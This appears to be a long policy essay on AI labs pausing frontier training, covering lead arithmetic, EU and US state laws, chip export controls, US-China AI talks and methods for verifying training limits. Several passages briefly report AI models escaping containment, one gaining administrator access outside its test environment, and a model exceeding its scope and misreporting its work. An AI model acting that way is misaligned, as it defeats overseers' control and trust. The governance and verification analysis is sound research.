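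Rivals had 35 days to respond to Anthropic's delay before Amodei's November essay made it widely known. The company first disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI and Google both released new models during those five weeks. On 30 November Altman and Brockman answered with their call for shared standards but did not announce a delay of their own.

It is still early, and a company might postpone a training run without telling anyone. The silence also fits two of the theories described earlier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower also holds back once it has caught up, while in Hoel's model of pollution it never does. Rivals' behavior as of December 2026 can't show which theory is right, because the two differ only after a rival has caught up.

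### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers a six-week delay "substantial" because leads are so short, usually no more than a few months over US rivals and 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. The table shows the length of each slowdown divided by the size of the lead, assuming that the leader makes no progress while it waits and that its rivals continue at their usual speed.

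| Lead at the start | Share used up by an 11-day pause | Share used up by a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 69% |
| 3 months | 12% | 46% |
| 6 months | 6% | 23% |
| 12 months | 3% | 12% |

Two six-week delays would use up almost all of a company's three-month lead over its nearest American rival. If the company was also 12 months ahead of the best Chinese developer, it could delay eight times before China caught up. On Amodei's figures, then, Anthropic would lose its lead over American competitors long before it lost its lead over Chinese ones. This weakens the claim that fear of China makes a short delay impossible. It also means that a rule covering only American companies could give each of them considerably more time to be cautious.

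The lead over Chinese labs may be smaller than Amodei thinks. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Not all open models are Chinese, but some of the strongest are, including Moonshot's. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

Anthropic has probably lost less than the table suggests, because it has not stopped all its research. UA.News notes that smaller experiments continue, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay but not all of it. But he has also said that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

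The 14-day wait causes less delay per model, but it recurs. If Anthropic trained a new model every three months that advanced the frontier, the wait would be in effect about 15 percent of the time. The company could keep using its previous model for research during those days, so the wait would slow it by less than 15 percent, and perhaps by very little if the new model was only slightly better.

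These delays also have to be compared with the company's current pace. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. A single six-week delay would reduce this acceleration but not cancel it. Even if the company made no progress during those six weeks, the other 46 weeks at twice the old speed would bring 77 percent more progress than the whole of the previous year, or 15 percent more at the low end of METR's range.

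### Other reasons to slow down

Several of the pauses can be explained without any wish to influence rivals. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed its own accidents. A company whose agents keep escaping has to repair its containment whatever its rivals do, if only because it could be liable for the damage. Amodei maintains that no incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, which makes it a better example of voluntary leadership. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the prospectus also described tests in which four Anthropic models had reached real computer systems outside their test environments. In one test, an early model gained administrator access to such a system. These failures may not have caused the delay, but they gave the company good reason to be cautious.

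OpenAI may have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of ordinary product quality. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model was "staying within scope and authorization" and with how it reported its work to users. Both are safety problems, but they would also bother business customers, so OpenAI could have dropped the model for commercial reasons even if it had no concern about wider risks.

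The effect of stock market listings is harder to judge. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. A serious accident in the weeks before could have ruined the sale, so extra caution served its investors as well as the public. But delaying model launches would reduce its revenue. OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. AP connects the delay with OpenAI's safety work, whereas Yeni Şafak reports that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Either way, a company that isn't about to sell shares can pause more easily. Pressure for regulation was also growing in Washington, which gave every company a reason to appear responsible.

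Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on time, on 9 November, the month it had planned to begin pretraining their successor. A delay at the start of training does not reduce sales until the date when the finished model would have gone on the market. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, so the eventual loss could be large, but it will come in 2027. The Soviet Union also gave up little at first when it halted nuclear tests in 1958.

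Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to this cost. The shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, and Tech Trenches takes an early rise that morning as a sign that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. But the delay had been in the prospectus since October, so it was not new information. The index company MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The essay also contained other information that mattered to investors. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

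### A delay nobody outside can see

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Tech Trenches therefore regards the delay as a promise that outsiders cannot check, made by a company that benefits from looking careful.

The prospectus partly answers this. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. Anthropic also listed the delay among its business risks and, according to Yeni Şafak, warned that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. Hermalin's theory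 suggests that rivals should find this admission to potential investors more convincing than an essay in which the same delay makes the company look good.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic postponed a run, but not how far preparations had advanced by November or whether the company could have started then anyway. Rivals reading it would also have reason to expect the restraint to be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but wants any further pacing to cover the whole industry. He adds that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

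The 14-day wait is even harder to observe, because Anthropic has to decide which research counts as safety work and which would make future models more capable, and the same experiment can do both. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say in his essay whether anyone will check which jobs used the new model during the 14 days, or publish a record of them.

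## Governments that act first, and talks between the United States and China

Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait whenever it likes, and nothing requires its rivals to wait at all. A government could impose the same rule on every developer in its territory and penalise those that broke it. Such a law has little force abroad, but the government can still lead by example if foreign companies follow the law or foreign legislatures copy it. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that might spread in this way. None of these laws limits how much computation a developer may use for training.

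### How a law can work abroad

After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, some companies extended its privacy protections to customers elsewhere, and other countries wrote similar laws. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted that parts of European AI law would have a comparable influence. They call this a de facto "Brussels effect" when a company changes its products in other markets too, because one version is cheaper than two, and a de jure effect when other legislatures adopt similar rules.

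They expected the de facto effect to be strongest where the European market is large, customers will accept somewhat higher prices or less capable products, and a separate version is expensive to make. These conditions favour modest duties over deep restraint. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it in Europe, and a European testing requirement costs it 1. The developer runs the tests, and its customers in Brazil benefit too.

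Now suppose that Europe capped the computation used to train any model sold there, and that a model under the cap would earn 30 percent less wherever the developer sold it. The developer would earn 70 if it complied worldwide and 80 if it left the European market. If it sold the weaker model only in Europe, it would earn 94, minus the cost of making a second model. The cap would not prevent the larger training run if the developer left Europe or made a separate model for it.

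Companies sometimes give up part of the European market. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave developers based in the EU no right to use them.

### What has happened to the European rules

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was most likely for some of the products it classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and certain software for managing workers. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the first high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A jurisdiction that delays its own rules also gives others less reason to hurry.

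They were more cautious about foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. The proposal had no special rules for these models, but they noted that the EU might add some. The EU did, and the rules have applied since August 2025. Developers of models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess systemic risks and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

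A code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

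On paper, the code goes further than most voluntary pledges, because signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Most of the leading signatories had also published safety frameworks before they signed, so it is hard to tell how much the code changed. The best argument for a de facto effect is that American companies now answer to a regulator that can penalize them over how they test the same models they sell everywhere.

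The European duties apply to models that a developer puts on the European market. A company could train a much larger model in Texas or Hangzhou, use it only for its own research, and have no duties to the Commission. This gap is serious if Amodei is right about the danger of recursive self-improvement, which happens inside companies before any sale.

### California, New York and Illinois

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European AI law, because China had borrowed from European legislation before. On frontier AI, American states have so far done more than China, which has regulated AI through narrower rules on matters such as recommendation algorithms and synthetic images. South Korea seems to fit the prediction of a de jure effect better. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the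 European high-risk category.

The American laws also draw on earlier American policy. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 first appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden that required developers to report large training runs to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. New York followed California with the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed with SB 315.

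New York copied much of California's law and ended up with weaker duties than it had first planned. Its legislature originally passed a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The main duties the two laws share are to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

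California's rules cover developers' internal use of their own models, which the European rules largely omit. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The summaries do not stop anyone from using a model, but they give at least one government a reason to ask questions.

Each additional state that passes a similar law brings in few new developers, because California's law already covers almost every American frontier developer. It mainly makes the rules harder to remove. That could matter because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Siegmann and Anderljung raised the possibility of a "California effect", in which federal law follows California's, but Congress has not yet adopted California's approach.

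### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Japan and Canada followed in 2025, but China has not signed.

States that ratify the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people harmed by AI systems, require risk assessments, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. For private companies, a state may apply the convention's principles directly or meet the convention's aims by other means.

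The convention would hardly affect large training runs even if every signatory ratified it. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. By the autumn of 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

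### Export controls

The most forceful government action on frontier training has been to restrict another country's developers. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule that extends the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

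According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence from anyone who supplies controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres that share a workload count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among them. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

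The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 750 H100s would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about four years to reach California's 10^26. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips for ordinary work, but not for training near the frontier. It comes much closer to capping large training runs than anything in the European or state laws, but it applies only to a rival of the United States.

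Such controls could support leadership by example if the United States used the extra time for restraint, but the administration does not describe that as their purpose. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

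It is also uncertain how much time the controls gain. The H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump said that he would accept a complete end to chip sales, but that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The more chips China makes for itself, the less a future treaty or an American threat could restrain Chinese training runs.

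Beijing treats the controls as an attempt to hold China back. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. BIS (2026), the agency responsible for the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from evading existing national security restrictions. But the agency's mission statement, printed below the announcement, includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", which gives Chinese officials some grounds for their view.

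The United States could offer to relax its controls on chips in return for Chinese restraint on AI, but so far it has used them in other bargains. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a gradual de-escalation in which the United States eased controls on chips such as the H200 and China suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals. A similar exchange for limits on training would be harder to arrange, because chips and minerals can be counted when they arrive at a port, whereas the United States would have to find out whether a Chinese training run had stopped. The United States may also have less room to relax controls under the new Congress, since an analyst quoted by The Straits Times expects Democrats to press for stricter ones.

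### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round.

The United States and China reached one agreement in 2024. In November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short, had no means of verification, and did nothing to slow the development of AI. Neither side gave up much by making it, because no government wants to lose control of its own arsenal.

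Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Commentators disagreed about the result. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) says that the presidents signed nothing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

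When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

Bessent explained the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Nine days later, officials still had to settle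 the channel's details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Exchanging testing methods may be more useful for limiting training than an incident channel. Governments that measured dangerous capabilities in the same way would have a shared measure to use if they later wanted to agree on a limit. An incident channel could keep an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face from becoming a crisis. But it depends on a government choosing to report what went wrong, and one that was secretly breaking a promise would not use it.

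### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. At the same summit, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but needed care, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

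The next day Trump told reporters that AI might be "too super", and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a notable change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. The agreement is compatible with his speech in Shenzhen if he objects to global institutions but not to a deal between two leaders. KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

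Bessent announced a more specific result the same day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, but according to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but not limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

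This understanding includes both leading AI powers, so participation is as good as it could be. It is doubtful that the understanding requires either side to change much, because both armed forces could probably claim to follow it already. Nobody can judge compliance, because the understanding has no text.

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed on AI | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing | A joint statement or second round |
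| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Verification |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing signed | Any specific commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Operating details for the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in major military operations, by American accounts | A written text |

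Talks between the United States and China have produced more in the last four months of 2026 than in the two years before. Both governments were worried about accidents and cyberattacks, and both wanted to calm a trade dispute. As far as anyone has said publicly, the talks did not follow from any company's example.

### Whether any government has held back its own developers

No government is known to have limited its own frontier training to persuade others to do the same. The EU has come closest to leading by example because it accepted regulatory costs before other large economies did. However, it has little of the world's computing capacity, and most of the companies its rules affect are American. If the EU capped large training runs at home, it would give up little compared with the United States or China, and they would have little reason to copy it.

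The United States has the most to give up, but the White House Accord sets no limit on training. Trump said after Shenzhen that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries that out, a future American limit on training would be harder to evade, though he presented the policy as a way to keep investment at home.

China requires companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, largely to control the chatbots' output. It has not announced a limit on training. Some Chinese developers may train smaller models than they would like because they lack chips, but American officials would be wrong to interpret this as restraint.

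Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly what would make it limit its own developers first. Trump's remark about guardrails suggests that he might accept limits that applied to both countries at once. Xi also speaks of what the two countries should do together, while his ministries want the United States to lift its chip restrictions. Each side is offering something like a conditional commitment, but neither has specified a threshold, a date or a way to tell whether the other has met the condition. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could begin to specify these terms.

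## Whether others can verify restraint

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said how it would check whether the other had limited its AI developers. Each would want to know this even without a treaty. If a company pauses training and its rivals can't tell, the pause gives them no reason to trust it. If a rival secretly keeps training, the company that paused won't know that it should start again. Verification, which means checking whether another party is doing what it says, addresses both problems. A leader can do much to prove its own restraint, but it usually can't check a rival's without that rival's consent.

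In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, Yonadav Shavit described an early and influential scheme for checking training runs. Chips would store evidence of what they computed, developers would keep records that explained the evidence, and governments would track chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues sort ten methods by what they require. A state can use some, such as satellites, without another state's permission, while others require access to that state's facilities or special rules for chips.

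### Chips, buildings and electricity

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few factories can make. In a summary of proposals for monitoring AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic lists inspecting chip factories, watching for new ones and keeping records of sales, including sales of consumer hardware. These records show how many chips exist and who bought them, but not what the buyers did with them, and they miss any chips that changed hands unofficially.

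The chip count would have to be very accurate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that Google had roughly 3 million H100 equivalents in late 2025. A 1 percent error would be 30,000 chips, almost twice the 16,000 that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in ten weeks.

The United States can collect sales records from American chip designers without asking China, and other governments can do the same for chip factories in Taiwan and chip equipment makers in the Netherlands. But as China makes more of its own chips, a growing share of the records will be Chinese. Other governments will see those only if Beijing agrees to share them or their intelligence services obtain them.

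Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 16,000 of them need about 22 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's permission. However, many ordinary data centres use that much electricity, so power use alone doesn't reveal whether a developer is carrying out a training run it promised not to do.

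A chip can also help show where it is. If it answers a signal within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. An exporting country can make this a condition of sale, which requires willing buyers but no treaty. The method doesn't cover chips that China makes itself.

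### Records of what the chips computed

Under Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with its data and settings. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer to show which run produced each snapshot, then repeats parts of the run to check whether the results match. A developer that had done an undeclared run would have snapshots it could not explain.

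The inspector doesn't need to check many chips. If an undeclared run used a share *f* of a developer's chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one used in the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A sample of 60 gives a 95 percent chance if the run used 5 percent of the chips, and a sample of 300 gives the same chance if it used 1 percent. These sample sizes are nearly the same whether the developer has 10,000 chips or a million.

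Repeating part of a run would also be affordable. One percent of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 1,600 H100s about a week and cost about $540,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Secrecy is the harder problem, since developers and governments would not want a foreign inspector to see their models or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, examines how chips could report the amount of computation a job used without revealing its contents. It also discusses how an adversary might attack each mechanism and lists open research questions.

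A simpler approach limits how fast chips can communicate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* observes that cables between server racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, while a rack that only answers users' questions in text needs very little bandwidth. Governments could replace the cables with ones about 4,000 times slower, or attach devices that confirm a rack is sending no more than 100 kilobytes a second. Based on the Google figures in the proposal, a rack produces about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or only about 25 kilobytes of text.

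Training across many racks, by contrast, requires the racks to exchange very large updates repeatedly. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one copy would take 5 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second and 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Limiting bandwidth between racks is attractive for existing data centres because it needs no new chips, but it requires physical access to the cables, and better methods of training with little communication would make it less effective. A company could accept the limit voluntarily and a government could impose it at home, but neither could attach devices to a rival's racks without the rival's agreement.

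Governments cannot yet rely on most of the technology for verifying limits on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, with enough overlap that verification would still work if one approach failed. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that states could verify some agreements, provided they first make large political and technical investments.

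Even perfect records would cover only the chips an inspector knew about. A developer could open every log in every declared data centre and still be unable to prove that it had no chips elsewhere.

### Inspectors and staff

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside employees at AI laboratories and data centres, with the power to question staff and examine hardware. It argues that an unapproved training run would then be extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for the sites inspectors visit, but they can't question staff or examine hardware at sites they don't know about.

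Inspectors of frontier AI would also have to be present almost all the time, or use devices that report continuously. An inspector who came on one random day each year would have a 19 percent chance of arriving during a ten-week run. Good records would reveal the run at the next visit, but that could be almost a year away. On Amodei's figures, a lag that long could use up the whole American lead over China before the United States responded. In the repeated game described earlier, rivals with the example payoffs could tolerate a lag of six quarters, but only because neither could win the race in the meantime.

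A company or government can offer to admit inspectors without waiting for others to do the same. Gorbachev did this in 1985, when he offered to admit Americans if they joined his nuclear test moratorium. Such visits reassure the other side about the host, but the host learns nothing about the other side unless that side also admits inspectors.

Employees may notice what inspectors miss. If 200 people work on a secret training run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 percent. But real workers can be much less willing to talk. Tens of thousands worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet its scale stayed secret for 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention.

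A government can protect whistleblowers at home without foreign consent, as California's SB 53 does for employees who report catastrophic risks, but it can't protect engineers in China. Even American employees may hesitate to speak up. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz leaves open whether OpenAI was right but worries that the firings could make others more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

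### Embedded evaluators in practice

In his September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Evaluators with an employee's access could confirm facts that satellite images can't show, such as when a training run began or whether researchers followed Anthropic's 14-day wait.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI towards keeping this promise. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level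 access* adds that METR may say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Rivals may have less confidence in Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it.

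An earlier METR investigation, separate from the embedded programme, shows what outsiders can learn. Anthropic has said it will take extra security and monitoring measures by the time AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. In August it reported that its models had not reached that point. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the claim, with access to internal test scores, details of how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which put the claim in doubt. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold already.

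Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing about the cause of the speed-up. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded this drawback in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. If he is right, full openness could make the race more dangerous. An evaluator trusted by both American and Chinese developers could see the details without publishing them, but none exists.

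OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out their terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; to publish what employees tell it, needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
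| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

These are useful studies by capable organisations, and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily. But Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access, and the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages or speak to whomever they like. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A rival could not learn from any of these assessments whether OpenAI had stopped a training run.

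### Comparing models by perplexity

A company's evaluators can't compare its models with another company's unless both companies use the same measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November by People Matters, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen.

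Suppose a model reads a text of two tokens and gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the square root of their product, is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

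OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 for the model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

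A limit on perplexity would have a clear advantage over a limit on FLOP because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the computation used. A developer that found a more efficient method would still reach the limit. Cotra considers perplexity a natural measure for many possible pacing schemes.

Pachocki admits that comparing companies is difficult because they train on different data and test on different texts. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a document into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, while another's divides it into 200 and scores 1.00. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives 200 for both, so the models predict the document equally well. But a rule against going below 0.90 would stop only the first company.

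Microsoft was able to publish a comparable score, 0.819, because its model divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI's does and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested that companies measure prediction per byte of text instead, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. That would correct for differences in how models divide text, but companies would still need a common test that none of their models had seen in training.

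Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence, which would make it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be.

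A binding limit would also give a company a reason to report a higher score than it achieved, if a low score required it to stop, whereas now it may want to advertise a low one. Evaluators would therefore have to run the test themselves and make sure they had the company's best model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, so for now his measure offers transparency but does not restrain any company.

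### Thresholds that weaken every year

Limits on FLOP are easier to state but become less effective as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain cited in MIRI's draft treaty, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. If AI-assisted research raised the yearly factor to six, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24. The smaller training run would also be much harder to find.

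| To reach the same capability in ten weeks | Now | In two years, at threefold a year | In two years, at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, in FLOP | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| H100 chips | 16,000 | About 1,800 | About 440 |
| Electricity, in megawatts | 22 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

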